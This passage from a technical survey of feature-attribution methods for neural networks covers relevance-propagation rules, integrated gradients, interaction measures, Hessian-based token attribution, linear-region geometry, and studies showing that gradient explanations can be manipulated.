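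The cause is easiest to see in the $z^+$-rule. Each neuron divides its amount among the neurons below in non-negative shares that add up to 1. The shares for each layer form a matrix, and applying these matrices in turn to the amounts at the top gives the heatmap. Each layer mixes the amounts a little more, so information about where they started is lost.

In an example network with two neurons per layer, the left neuron passes 70% of its share of the score to the left neuron below and 30% to the right one, and the right neuron passes 40% to the left and 60% to the right. If the whole score starts on the left, 57.5% of it is on the left after four layers. If it starts on the right, 56.7% of it is on the left after four layers. If the two starting neurons represented different classes, their explanations would be almost identical.

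In general, the product of many such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which has the form $c\,\gamma^\top$ for two fixed vectors $c$ and $\gamma$. Applied to any vector $v$ of amounts at the top, it gives

$$c\,\gamma^\top v = (\gamma^\top v)\, c,$$

so the result is always $c$ times a number. Programs usually rescale a heatmap before displaying it, which removes the number too. The vector $c$ still depends on the image, because the shares depend on the activations. Heatmaps can therefore look different for different photographs and follow the outlines of objects, while being the same for every class.

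Montavon and colleagues wanted explanations to satisfy conservation and positivity, which make the shares add up to 1 and keep them non-negative. Passing amounts down in such shares cannot move two explanations further apart, and it brings them closer wherever the neurons pass amounts to the same neurons below. Rules that allow negative shares can move explanations further apart. For example, if the left neuron passed on 120% and −20%, and the right neuron −50% and 150%, the difference between the two explanations would grow by a factor of 1.7 per layer. Signed rules keep the classes apart, but they can also amplify small differences, which is one reason to want something smoother than the gradient.

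Sixt and Landgraf point out that developers of the method had seen signs of this problem. The 2017 tutorial by Montavon and colleagues recommends using few fully connected layers, in which every neuron feeds every neuron of the next layer, because with many such layers the amounts lose their connection to the predicted concept.

### Mixed rules and benchmarks with known answers

Defenders of the approach have responded mainly by changing the rules. The 2019 overview recommends combining the $\epsilon$-rule, the same rule without $\epsilon$, and the gamma rule. Kohlbrenner and colleagues (2020) use the $z^+$-rule in the convolutional layers and a signed rule, equivalent to gradient times input, in the fully connected layers near the output. With this combination, the heatmap does depend on which class is being explained.

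Sixt and Landgraf accept this as a partial improvement. Suppose the last convolutional layer has an 8 by 8 grid of locations. The signed rule can raise or lower the amount at each of the 64 locations, depending on the class. In the layers below, the $z^+$-rule spreads each amount over the pixels in a pattern that hardly depends on the later convolutional layers. The combination works because convolutional networks mix little information between distant locations, so amounts that start far apart stay apart. The resulting map differs between classes in its coarse structure but not in its fine detail. It may be enough for someone who only wants to know which object in a photograph the network responded to.

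Choosing the rules still takes judgement. The overview advises users to examine the layers of their network and to ask people which kind of explanation they understand best. This advice is sensible for designing a display, but following it cannot show whether the explanation is true of the model.

A stronger defence comes from tasks where the relevant parts of the image are known. According to Sixt and Landgraf, Arras and colleagues (2022) used CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes of simple solids with questions about them. Each question concerns particular objects, which a good heatmap should highlight. The $z^+$-rule did this especially well. Arras and colleagues suggested that the insensitivity to later layers might matter only in networks with very many layers.

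Sixt and Landgraf repeated the set-up with a network that answered 93.47% of the questions correctly, close to the original's 93.3%. They computed 1,000 heatmaps for the correct answer, for a wrong answer of the same kind and for a different question about the same scene. The highlighted region moved when the question changed, but the heatmap looked the same when only the answer changed, even though the evidence for "sphere" should differ from the evidence for "cube".

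They attribute the good benchmark result to the network's design. The network forms every pair of the 64 locations in its image features and attaches an encoding of the question to each pair. Because the question enters before the later layers, the activations at matching locations respond to it. The $z^+$-rule divides amounts in proportion to activations, so it highlights these locations whatever the last layers do with them.

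Both results can be correct. The benchmark tests whether a heatmap highlights the object the question is about, and the $z^+$-rule passes, but it doesn't test whether the heatmap reflects the choice of answer. If a user retrained only the last layers so that the network answered "sphere" instead of "cube", the heatmap would stay the same.

The rules can also be defended without the Taylor derivation. Bach and colleagues proposed backward rules on the basis of their conservation property before deep Taylor decomposition existed. Montavon and colleagues prove that their own rules are conservative and never give negative contributions using only the fact that the shares are non-negative and add up to 1. An invalid root therefore affects neither these properties nor the benchmark results. But without a valid root, the contributions are no longer slopes times deviations from a reference, and they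 have no meaning beyond the rule that produced them.

This matters because some advocates have cited the theory as a reason to trust the results. Holzinger, Samek and colleagues (2022) listed the theoretical underpinning of layer-wise relevance propagation among its main advantages and said that it made the method trustworthy. Sixt and Landgraf see no way to repair the theory. Without it, users have to test the heatmaps themselves, for instance by requesting a heatmap for a different class or by randomising the weights of the last layer. If the heatmap stays the same after either change, it cannot explain why the network preferred one class to another.

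## Curvature and interactions: what the first-order terms leave out

The layer-by-layer rules keep the total exact, but they don't compare the input with a single reference point. Expanding the whole score at one base point allows that comparison, though the first-order terms usually don't sum to the full change in the score. Several methods are designed to recover the difference, some by measuring how the gradient changes and others by averaging the gradient along a path from the base point to the input.

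### Two kinds of second-order term

Let $d_i = x_i - \tilde{x}_i$ be the deviation of input $i$ and $H$ the Hessian at the base point. The second-order part of the remainder is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, d^\top H d = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i H_{ii}\, d_i^2 + \sum_{i<j} H_{ij}\, d_i d_j .$$

The diagonal entry $H_{ii}$ measures how the slope in input $i$ changes as that input changes. Its term involves only input $i$, so we can add it to that input's contribution. In the circle example, the whole remainder consisted of these diagonal terms.

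The off-diagonal entry $H_{ij}$ measures how the slope in input $i$ changes as input $j$ changes. Its term is an *interaction*, which belongs to the pair and not to either input. When there are many inputs, interactions far outnumber the other terms. An image of 28 by 28 pixels, for example, has 784 diagonal terms and 306,936 interactions.

### A product and a saturated unit

The function $f(x) = x_1 x_2$ has a score of 6 at $(2, 3)$ and a root at the origin. Both partial derivatives are zero at the origin, so the first-order expansion there gives each input a contribution of 0 and leaves the entire score in the remainder. The second-order term is $1 \cdot 2 \cdot 3 = 6$, and all of it comes from the interaction between the inputs because the Hessian's diagonal is zero. Gradient times input, which uses the gradient at $(2, 3)$, gives each input 6. It counts the interaction twice, as it does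 for any product of two inputs.

Curvature in a single input causes a different failure. Srinivas and Fleuret's saturated unit, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)$, has a score of 1 at $x = 2$, but gradient times input gives 0 there. Expanding around the root $x = 0$, where the slope is 1, gives $1 \times 2 = 2$, twice the score. The Hessian does not capture the bend at $x = 1$, or any other border between linear regions in a ReLU network.

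Adding higher-order terms fixes the problem for polynomials, but not for smooth functions in general. The function $\tanh(x)$ also saturates, and its value at $x = 2$ is 0.96. Expanded at zero, its first-order estimate is 2. Including terms up to the third order gives −0.67, up to the fifth 3.6, and up to the seventh −3.3. The series converges only for inputs within about 1.57 of zero, and beyond that distance each further term makes the estimate worse.

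### Averaging the gradient along a line

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed a remedy that needs no second derivatives in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). This is *integrated gradients*, which replaces the slope at one point with the average slope along the line from the base point to the input:

$$\phi_i(x) = (x_i - \tilde{x}_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(\tilde{x} + t(x - \tilde{x})\big)\, dt .$$

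To see why these terms add up, let $g(t) = f(\tilde{x} + t(x - \tilde{x}))$ be the score after a fraction $t$ of the journey. By the chain rule,

$$g'(t) = \sum_i (x_i - \tilde{x}_i)\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(\tilde{x} + t(x - \tilde{x})\big).$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives $g(1) - g(0) = f(x) - f(\tilde{x})$ on the left and $\sum_i \phi_i(x)$ on the right, so conservation holds for any base point.

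For the product, the gradient at $(2t, 3t)$ is $(3t, 2t)$. Its average is $(1.5, 1)$, and multiplying by the deviations of 2 and 3 gives a contribution of 3 for each input. For the saturated unit, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5 and the contribution is 1.

| Function and input | Score | Gradient at the root | Gradient at the input | Average gradient |
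|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 x_2$ at $(2, 3)$ | 6 | 0 and 0 | 6 and 6 | 3 and 3 |
| $1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)$ at $2$ | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The kink in the saturated unit causes no problem because the line crosses it at a single point, but a line that runs along a kink can cause one. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives the example of $\max(x_1, x_2)$ on the line from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$. The two inputs are equal everywhere on this line, so the gradient does not exist at any point on it and the method gives no result.

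Bazen and colleagues had already used this averaging to study wage gaps, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn trace integrated gradients to a rule that Aumann and Shapley published in 1974 for sharing a cost among the people who cause it.

The silly rules that Bach and colleagues constructed show that an exact total is weak evidence on its own. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) makes the more modest claim that an exact total gives meaning to the sign and size of each contribution, as a share of the change in score. An exact total also guarantees that if the input differs from the base point in only one variable, that variable receives the whole change. The gradient at the input fails this test on the saturated unit.

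Integrated gradients depends only on the function the network computes, so two networks with different layers and identical outputs get identical contributions. The layer-by-layer rules do not guarantee this. Integrated gradients also does not depend on the units of the inputs. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) lists this property as affine scale invariance, which means that if we shift and stretch an input, and adjust the base point and the model to match, the contributions stay the same. Any method that multiplies slopes by deviations from a fixed base point has this property, but contributions from the nearest root do not.

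### What averaging leaves open

Every point on either axis is a root of $x_1 x_2$. At the point $(2, 3)$, integrated gradients gives the two inputs contributions of 3 and 3 from the root $(0, 0)$, 1.5 and 4.5 from $(1, 0)$, and 6 and 0 from $(0, 3)$. Each pair adds up to 6. In the last case the second input contributes 0 because it has the same value at the root.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* suggests a black image as the base point for image networks and an embedding of zeros for text. It adds that most deep networks have a base point where the prediction is near zero, which makes it an approximate root. Sarpong and Commey list other choices, including the average input, a blurred copy of the image and a paraphrase of the sentence. Some researchers average the contributions over many base points from the training data, so the result depends on which data they draw from.

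The path is also a choice, because the proof of conservation gives the same total for any smooth path between the two points. Suppose we go from $(0, 0)$ to $(2, 3)$ by raising the first input to 2 and then the second to 3. The product stays at zero while the first input rises, so the second input gets all 6. Raising the inputs in the opposite order gives all 6 to the first. Sarpong and Commey describe published alternatives to the straight line, such as paths that adapt to the model, paths from a blurred image to a sharp one, and paths that a generative model defines.

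The Shapley value averages over these two orders, so it also gives 3 and 3. This agreement can make the equal split look more factual than it is. Setting either input to zero would remove the whole score, not half of it. The method gives 3 and 3 because it has to express a property of the pair as one number per input.

In some cases the single numbers hide the interaction completely. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, trained a network on the exclusive-or function, which is high when exactly one of two inputs is on. With both inputs off as the base point, integrated gradients gave the same contributions when both were off and when both were on. A polynomial with the same four values shows why:

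$$f(x) = x_1 + x_2 - 2 x_1 x_2 .$$

On the way to $(1, 1)$, each slope falls steadily from 1 to −1 and averages zero, so both contributions are 0, the same as when neither input changes.

### Crediting pairs of inputs

Janizek and colleagues respond by giving pairs of inputs their own terms. The contribution $\phi_i(x)$ is itself a function of the input, so they apply integrated gradients to it a second time and ask how much of $\phi_i$ comes from input $j$. For two different inputs the result is

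$$\Gamma_{ij}(x) = (x_i - \tilde{x}_i)(x_j - \tilde{x}_j) \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\, \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\, \partial x_j}\big(\tilde{x} + \alpha\beta(x - \tilde{x})\big)\, d\alpha\, d\beta .$$

This method, *Integrated Hessians*, resembles the off-diagonal part of the second-order remainder, but it averages the second derivative along the line instead of taking it at one point. The terms $\Gamma_{ij}$ over all $i$ and $j$ add up to the change in score. Subtracting the terms $\Gamma_{ij}$ with $j \neq i$ from $\phi_i$ leaves $\Gamma_{ii}$, the "main effect" of input $i$.

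For the exclusive-or polynomial at $(1, 1)$, the two main effects are 0.5 each and the pair receives −1. They still add up to zero, but they now differ from the values at $(0, 0)$, which are all zero. Janizek and colleagues obtained a negative interaction from their network in the same way. Computing the Hessian only at the input would have missed it, because the trained network was saturated at all four inputs and its second derivatives there were zero.

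ReLU networks need an extra step. The function $\max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 2)$ is 2 at $(2, 2)$ but 0 at $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$, so the score comes from the combination of inputs. Yet every second derivative is zero wherever it exists. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU in the trained network, without retraining it, with the *softplus* function, $\tfrac{1}{\beta}\log(1 + e^{\beta z})$. This rounds off the corner by spreading the change of slope over a narrow band. A larger $\beta$ follows the ReLU more closely but can require more computing time. For a network with one layer, their bound on the number of gradient evaluations grows with $\beta^2$.

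The method can give useful results on text. Janizek and colleagues compared two classifiers of film reviews on the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a small transformer, classified it as positive with 98.2% confidence, while a convolutional network classified it as negative with 97.6% confidence. In DistilBERT, "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction. Interactions in the convolutional network were mostly negative, such as the one between "movie" and "bad".

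Janizek and colleagues also tested the methods on known interactions. They trained a network to predict a weighted sum of 20 pairwise terms among 10 random inputs, which it learned almost perfectly. They then removed interactions in the order of importance that each method gave, retrained the network and recorded how fast its error rose. According to the paper's text, Integrated Hessians outperformed every competitor on all five types of interaction, but a figure caption lists an approximate Shapley interaction index as an exception. That index takes far more computation. They estimated that it would need 1,000 hours for 1,000 samples with 500 inputs each.

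Integrated Hessians still does not separate interactions cleanly from the effects of single inputs. For $x_1 x_2$ at $(2, 3)$, the formulas give the pair 3 and each input a main effect of 1.5, although neither input has any effect without the other. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn argue that for a *pure interaction*, a function like this one that vanishes when either input is at its base value, a method should credit the pair alone. They isolate the pure part by switching inputs between their base values and their actual values:

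$$f(x_1, x_2) - f(x_1, \tilde{x}_2) - f(\tilde{x}_1, x_2) + f(\tilde{x}_1, \tilde{x}_2).$$

For the product, this is $6 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 6$. For the exclusive-or polynomial, it is −2, and each single input has an effect of 1. Integrated Hessians gave half of each interaction value.

The Shapley-Taylor index, another measure of interactions, does give all 6 to the pair. But if it can credit only single inputs and pairs, it has to divide the three-way effect in $x_1 x_2 x_3$ among three pairs. Any method that limits group size must assign larger interactions to the groups it allows. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn conclude that different criteria single out different methods and that researchers should state their goal before choosing a method.

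### How fourteen methods divide the higher-order terms

The same idea allows a comparison of methods that measure only single inputs. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, expand the score at a base point to a high order and sort the terms by the inputs they contain. Terms with one input, such as $x_1$ or $x_1^2$, form that input's *independent effect* $\psi(i)$. Terms that contain exactly the inputs in a set $S$ form the *interaction effect* $J(S)$. If the expansion is accurate,

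$$f(x) = f(\tilde{x}) + \sum_i \psi(i) + \sum_{|S| > 1} J(S).$$

Deng and colleagues prove that $J(S)$ equals the quantity obtained by switching inputs between their base and actual values, as in the four-term formula above. They also show that each of fourteen methods amounts to a rule for dividing these effects among the inputs.

The rules are easiest to compare on a single term, such as $x_1^2 x_2$. Its score at $(2, 3)$ is 12, and when measured from zero, all of it comes from the interaction between $x_1$ and $x_2$.

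| Method | What happens to an interaction term | $x_1 x_2$ (score 6) | $x_1^2 x_2$ (score 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order expansion at zero | omitted | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Occlusion: reset one input and record the drop | each input gets all of it | 6 and 6 | 12 and 12 |
| Gradient times input | each input gets its exponent times the term | 6 and 6 | 24 and 12 |
| Integrated gradients | shares follow the exponents | 3 and 3 | 8 and 4 |
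| Shapley value | equal shares | 3 and 3 | 6 and 6 |

Integrated gradients therefore splits an interaction equally only if the exponents are equal. The table's entry for gradient times input differs from the classification by Deng and colleagues, who say the method keeps only a first-order term. That is correct if one expands at the input. The other rows use an expansion around zero, however, and in that expansion the method counts higher-order terms several times.

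Deng and colleagues propose three principles for a faithful method. The expansion's error should be negligible, no input should receive credit for an effect that does not involve it, and the shares of each effect should add up to the full effect. Their example is a classifier that recognises a study room with the score $3\,x_{\text{book}} + 2\,x_{\text{desk}}\, x_{\text{lamp}}\, x_{\text{book}}$, where each variable is 1 if the object is present. With all three present, the score is 5. Occlusion gives the book 5 and the desk and lamp 2 each, which adds up to 9. The Shapley value gives the book about 3.67 and the desk and lamp about 0.67 each.

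Deng and colleagues show that deep Taylor decomposition can violate the principles, because within one layer the $z^+$-rule can credit an input with a positive weight for an interaction that takes place entirely among inputs with negative weights. Integrated gradients, the Shapley value and the simpler version of DeepLIFT satisfy all three principles. But the principles allow both a split of 8 and 4 and a split of 6 and 6. One can argue for equal shares because the term disappears if either input returns to zero, or for unequal shares because the term is more sensitive to a proportional change in $x_1$. Both sides would agree on these facts about the model.

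The experiments confirm the algebra more than the usefulness of the framework. For seven of the methods, Deng and colleagues computed contributions from the first- and second-order terms and compared them with the methods' actual output. On a small sigmoid network trained on handwritten digits, the average difference was at most 2.69%. However, they chose base points by adding random noise to the input, which probably kept the base points close to the input, where a second-order expansion is most accurate. They also avoided ReLU networks because their gradients are discontinuous. For a distant base point such as a black image, the series may fail as it does for $\tanh$. The switching formula for $J(S)$ still works there because it uses only values of the function.

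### A Hessian-based method for language models

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, bring second derivatives to the tokens of a language model. Their score $g$ is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the next token. They mask some of the earlier tokens, let $\Delta$ be the resulting difference between the original and the masked embeddings, and estimate the change in $g$ from the gradient at the masked text. The error of this estimate is exactly

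$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big|\Delta^\top H(\xi)\, \Delta\big|$$

for some point $\xi$ on the line between the two sets of embeddings. This is the second-order remainder again, with the Hessian moved to an intermediate point so that no higher orders are left over.

They also claim that if every eigenvalue of the Hessian (the curvature along a principal direction) is at least $\mu$ in absolute value, the error should be at least $\tfrac{1}{2}\mu\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$. That is wrong when some eigenvalues are positive and others negative. The Hessian of $x_1 x_2$ has eigenvalues 1 and −1. For a step from $(2, 0)$ to $(2, 3)$, the first-order estimate is 6, which is exactly right, but the claimed lower limit would require an error of at least 4.5. Pramanik and colleagues remark after the proof that the error may be small where signs cancel.

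HETA does not compute this remainder. It gives token $i$ the score

$$M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i),$$

with $\beta = \gamma = 0.5$ in most experiments. The factor $M_i$ follows attention through the layers and estimates how much information flows from the token to the position of the prediction. $I_i$ measures how far the model's predicted distribution shifts when the program masks the token. $S_i$ is the curvature term. The program multiplies the Hessian by random vectors of plus and minus ones and adds up the absolute values of the result.

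Because of the absolute values and the random vectors, $S_i$ reflects neither the sign of the curvature nor the token's actual deviation. The formula in the main text also uses only the token's own block of the Hessian, which leaves out interactions between tokens. An appendix defines $S_i$ with the token's full rows of the Hessian, which would include these interactions. In either version, the scores are never negative and need not add up to the change in $g$. HETA is better understood as a new measure of importance than as a correction to first-order contributions.

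Pramanik and colleagues' motivating example is also weaker than it looks. For $\max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 2)$, the gradient and the Hessian are both zero at $(0, 0)$, although moving to $(2.1, 0)$ would raise the score to 0.1. Integrated gradients from $(-1, -1)$ to $(0, 0)$ are also zero. The score is zero at both ends of that line, so there is no change for the contributions to account for, but Pramanik and colleagues see a failure to detect influence. Replacing the ReLU with a softplus hardly helps. With $\beta = 1$, five units below the switching point, its slope is 0.0067 and its second derivative is 0.0066.

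The reported gains are nonetheless large. Pramanik and colleagues tested four models: Qwen2.5 3B, GPT-J 6B, Phi-3-Medium 14B and Llama 3.1 70B. The LongRA benchmark separates related words such as "Japan" and "Tokyo" with distracting sentences. Soft-NC measures how much the model's output shifts when tokens are perturbed according to their attribution scores. With GPT-J on LongRA, HETA reached a Soft-NC of 10.3, against 1.87 for integrated gradients and 2.05 for the best of nine competitors.

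A second test used 2,000 passages that joined an irrelevant story to a scientific text containing the answer to a question. It measured the share of credit given to the answer's evidence minus the share given to the story. With non-negative scores that add up to 1, this difference cannot exceed 1, yet Pramanik and colleagues report between 4.25 and 5.10 for HETA and up to 3.78 for the closest competing method. Because these values don't fit the definition, the size of HETA's lead is hard to interpret.

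HETA's lead is smaller on older tests, which delete or insert tokens in order of importance. In the deletion test with GPT-J on LongRA, HETA scored 0.60, the competing method GiLOT 0.59 and integrated gradients 0.52, with a standard deviation of up to 0.04 between runs.

In one test by Pramanik and colleagues, HETA kept about three quarters of its lead over integrated gradients when its Hessian-based curvature term was removed. They moved internal values from a text with the relevant evidence into one without it, and checked whether a method ranked an evidence token among its top five. The full method succeeded in 86% of cases, HETA without the curvature term in 77%, and integrated gradients in 52%. Removing the masking term lowered HETA's result to 73%, and removing the attention factor lowered it to 70%. In a separate comparison, the error was 0.108 with equal weights and 0.254 with all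 the weight on curvature.

Computing second derivatives also takes time and memory. For 1,000 texts of 512 tokens, the full method took 455 seconds on GPT-J, compared with 240 seconds when squared gradients replaced the Hessian. At 2,048 tokens, the full method took 1,230 seconds. Approximating the Hessian and splitting the text into overlapping 512-token windows reduced this to 580 seconds, while the deletion score fell from 0.58 to 0.55. For Llama 3.1 70B, Pramanik and colleagues computed curvature in the last six layers only. They concede that windows may miss interactions between distant tokens, which a first-order method also leaves out.

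## Kinks and rapidly changing gradients

If no eigenvalue of a smooth function's Hessian exceeds $M$ in absolute value, the error of a first-order expansion at distance $r$ from the base point is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}Mr^2$. This bound assumes that the gradient changes continuously. It fails in a ReLU network across the borders between linear regions, where the gradient jumps although the Hessian is zero on both sides.

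An example with two inputs shows how much this can matter:

$$f(x) = x_1 + s(x_2),$$

where $s$ zigzags between 0 and 0.01 with slopes of +1 and −1, turning every 0.01. A network of about a hundred ReLUs can compute this function for $x_2$ between 0 and 1. The second input never moves the score by more than 0.01. But at $(1, 0.505)$ the gradient is $(1, 1)$, so the tangent plane predicts that raising $x_2$ by 0.3 will raise the score by 0.3. In fact the score stays at 1.005.

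Replacing each ReLU with a softplus makes the formula valid again but not useful, because the curvature at a softplus corner is $\beta/4$, which grows without limit as the softplus approaches the ReLU. If the gradient is never longer than $L$, the error is still at most $2Lr$, but this is twice the largest change the score could make. So when the base point lies across a border, a useful error bound requires knowledge of the particular network.

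### How far a linear region extends

The distance to the nearest border depends partly on how many regions there are. In *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014) studied the maximum number. A network with $N$ ReLUs has at most $2^N$ regions, because there are $2^N$ ways to switch the ReLUs on and off. They proved that the maximum grows exponentially with depth, because each layer can fold its input space so that several regions land on top of each other. The next layer then acts on all of those regions at once.

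Two units can produce a fold, such as the function $2\max(0, x) - 4\max(0, x - 0.5)$, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1. Applying this function ten times in a row takes 20 units and gives 1,024 linear pieces, each less than a thousandth wide, with slopes alternating between 1,024 and −1,024. A single layer of 20 units can divide a line into at most 21 pieces.

These counts require carefully chosen weights. Montúfar and colleagues point out that slightly changing the weights preserves all the regions, so the probability of drawing such a network at random is not zero, though it may be very small. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of a similar sawtooth network, and most of the teeth disappeared. They also trained fully connected networks on the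 MNIST digits and counted the regions along lines through the origin and a training image. The count started close to the number of units and stayed within a small factor of it throughout training. For 192 units, that means a few hundred regions at most, compared with a theoretical limit of $2^{192}$.

The same experiments show how far a linear approximation stays exact. From 10,000 sample points, the average distance to the nearest border was between about $0.4/N$ and $1.5/N$, which is 0.002 to 0.008 with 192 units. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing one pixel by two of its 256 grey levels moves the image by the longer of these distances. A digit with 100 white pixels is at distance 10 from a blank image, more than a thousand times as far.

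The follow-up paper, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), is less reassuring for this purpose than its title suggests. Hanin and Rolnick prove that the average number of regions has an upper bound that does not depend on depth. In a two-dimensional slice, a network with 60 units has about 1,800 regions. But when a network has no more units than inputs, the bound is again $2^N$, so for 192 units and 784 pixels it is no better than the worst case. The two papers rule out the exponential effect of depth for typical networks, but the regions are tiny even without it.

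The follow-up paper also gives a simple test, which compares the units switched on by the base point with those switched on by the input. Inputs that switch on exactly the same units form a convex set, so if the two patterns match, every point on the line between the base point and the input shares that pattern, and the expansion has no remainder. The implied roots of deep Taylor decomposition often fail even the weaker test of having the same gradient as the input.

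The error can still be small when the test fails. A hundred linear pieces can approximate the curve $x^2$ between 0 and 1 with the slope changing by only 0.02 at each border, so a tangent stays accurate across many regions. The zigzag has about as many borders, but its slope changes by 2 at each. Distinguishing these two cases requires comparing the gradients rather than counting regions.

### Shattered gradients

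Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) made this comparison for untrained networks with random weights in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*. They wanted to find out why very deep networks were hard to train, not to explain their decisions. Their smallest model had one input, one output and 200 ReLUs per layer. They computed its gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2.

With one hidden layer, the gradient resembled a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, and the gradient at one grid point gave almost no information about the gradient at the next.

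The reason is a matter of counting. The gradient is a sum over all paths from the input to the output, where each path contributes the product of its weights if every unit along it is on. Two inputs have similar gradients to the extent that they share active paths. Balduzzi and colleagues consider typical pairs of inputs, for which half the units in a layer are on for each input and a quarter are on for both. Of the units that are on for one input, half are then also on for the other, so each layer halves the shared fraction. After $L$ layers the correlation between the two gradients is

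$$\frac{1}{2^L},$$

which is about 0.001 for ten layers.

*Skip connections* slow this decay. They add a layer's input to its output, so part of the signal bypasses the ReLUs. Per layer, the bypass adds 1 to both the variance and the covariance of the gradients, while the ReLUs add 1 to the variance and ½ to the covariance. The correlation is therefore $(3/4)^L$, which still decays exponentially and is practically zero for 50 layers. Combining skip connections with batch normalisation and scaling down each layer's addition by a factor $\beta$ slows the decay much more. The correlation then falls roughly as $1/(\beta\sqrt{L})$. For 100 layers, Balduzzi and colleagues calculate a correlation of 0.7 with $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.1 with $\beta = 1$.

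They found the same pattern in untrained convolutional networks of up to 50 layers that processed CIFAR-10 photographs. As depth increased, the gradients for different images came to resemble independent noise much faster in networks without skip connections.

Later papers on explanation cite this work by Balduzzi and colleagues as evidence that gradients of deep networks are noisy, but it established less than that. They expected shattering to decrease during training. Their formulas describe typical pairs of inputs, however far apart, but two inputs in the same region have identical gradients at any depth. Transformers have skip connections throughout, so the $1/2^L$ formula describes current language models poorly.

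### Changing the explanation without changing the prediction

Trained classifiers provide more direct evidence. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) looked for changes to an image that a person would not notice and that altered the explanation as much as possible without changing the predicted label. They tested the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, using 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs.

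Randomly shifting each pixel up or down by 8 brightness levels left, on average, less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels in the top 1,000 for all three methods. Deliberately chosen changes had a larger effect. In one image, which the network correctly classified as a trailer truck, they moved the highlighted area to a cloud above the truck. Integrated gradients was the hardest method to attack.

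The figure for random noise needs careful interpretation, because a ranking of single pixels can change a great deal while the map looks much the same. The deliberate attacks changed the overall shape of the maps, but an appendix reports that random noise did not substantially change it.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can choose the new explanation. Starting from an image $x$ and a target map $h^t$, they adjusted a copy $x'$ by gradient descent to reduce

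$$\lVert h(x') - h^t \rVert^2 + \gamma\, \lVert g(x') - g(x) \rVert^2,$$

where $h$ is the explanation and $g$ the network's output. The first term pulls the explanation towards the target and the second holds the output in place. Because a ReLU network's second derivatives give the search no direction to follow, they used softplus units during the search and tested the result on the original network. They ran this on 100 images for each of six methods, including gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation, with the VGG-16 image classifier. A photograph of a dog acquired the explanation of a photograph of a cat. No classification changed, and the outputs typically moved by about a thousandth. Three other architectures gave comparable results.

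Dombrowski and colleagues explain this with the surface of all inputs that have the same output. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface. An attacker who moves along the surface keeps the output fixed while the gradient turns with the surface, and the speed at which it turns is the surface's curvature. For networks with softplus units, and gradients that do not shrink to zero, they prove that the direction of the gradient changes by at most

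$$\beta\, C\, d,$$

where $d$ is the distance travelled along the surface and $C$ depends on the weights. A ReLU network corresponds to an infinite $\beta$ and so has no such limit.

In the zigzag function, the inputs with a score of 1.005 form a jagged line. Moving from $(1, 0.505)$ to $(1, 0.515)$ crosses from one side of a tooth to the other. The score stays the same, but the gradient changes from $(1, 1)$ to $(1, -1)$, and gradient times input for $x_2$ changes from 0.505 to −0.515.

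Ghorbani and colleagues use the Hessian to explain why having many inputs makes gradients change more easily. A small step $\delta$ changes the gradient by about $H\delta$. For a score $g(w^\top x)$ with a single nonlinearity $g$, the relative change is $w^\top\delta\, g''/g'$, and changing many inputs slightly, each in the direction of its weight's sign, can make $w^\top\delta$ large. The example proves less than they intend, because every entry of the gradient changes by the same factor, so the map stays the same after the rescaling they apply in their experiments. The map's pattern can change only if at least two units respond to different combinations of inputs, as they do in any real network.

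Ghorbani and colleagues think these attacks do not discredit the methods. They are right about sensitivity, because the gradient correctly describes the network at both images, and the network itself responds differently to small changes around each one. Their defence is weaker for contributions. If two indistinguishable images have the same score, it is hard to accept that the dog's ears account for the score in one image and a cat-shaped patch accounts for it in the other.

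Changing the model instead of the image can also manipulate explanations. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) uses the fact that realistic inputs fill only a thin surface in the space of all inputs. The model's scores on that surface determine its slopes along the surface but not perpendicular to it. For example, if two inputs are always equal in the data, the models $x_1 + x_2$ and $11x_1 - 9x_2$ agree on every realistic case, although their gradients are $(1, 1)$ and $(11, -9)$. A company could therefore retrain a model to give innocent-looking explanations while making the same decisions.

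*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) concludes that a single local explanation gives no tangible information about a complex function unless one also assumes that the function is simple or that the explanation is stable nearby. This result is a worst case over all functions that fit the explanation, and a trained network is not an arbitrary function. Still, the practical advice seems sound, and anyone who publishes a heatmap can recompute it on slightly noisy copies of the input and report how much it changes.

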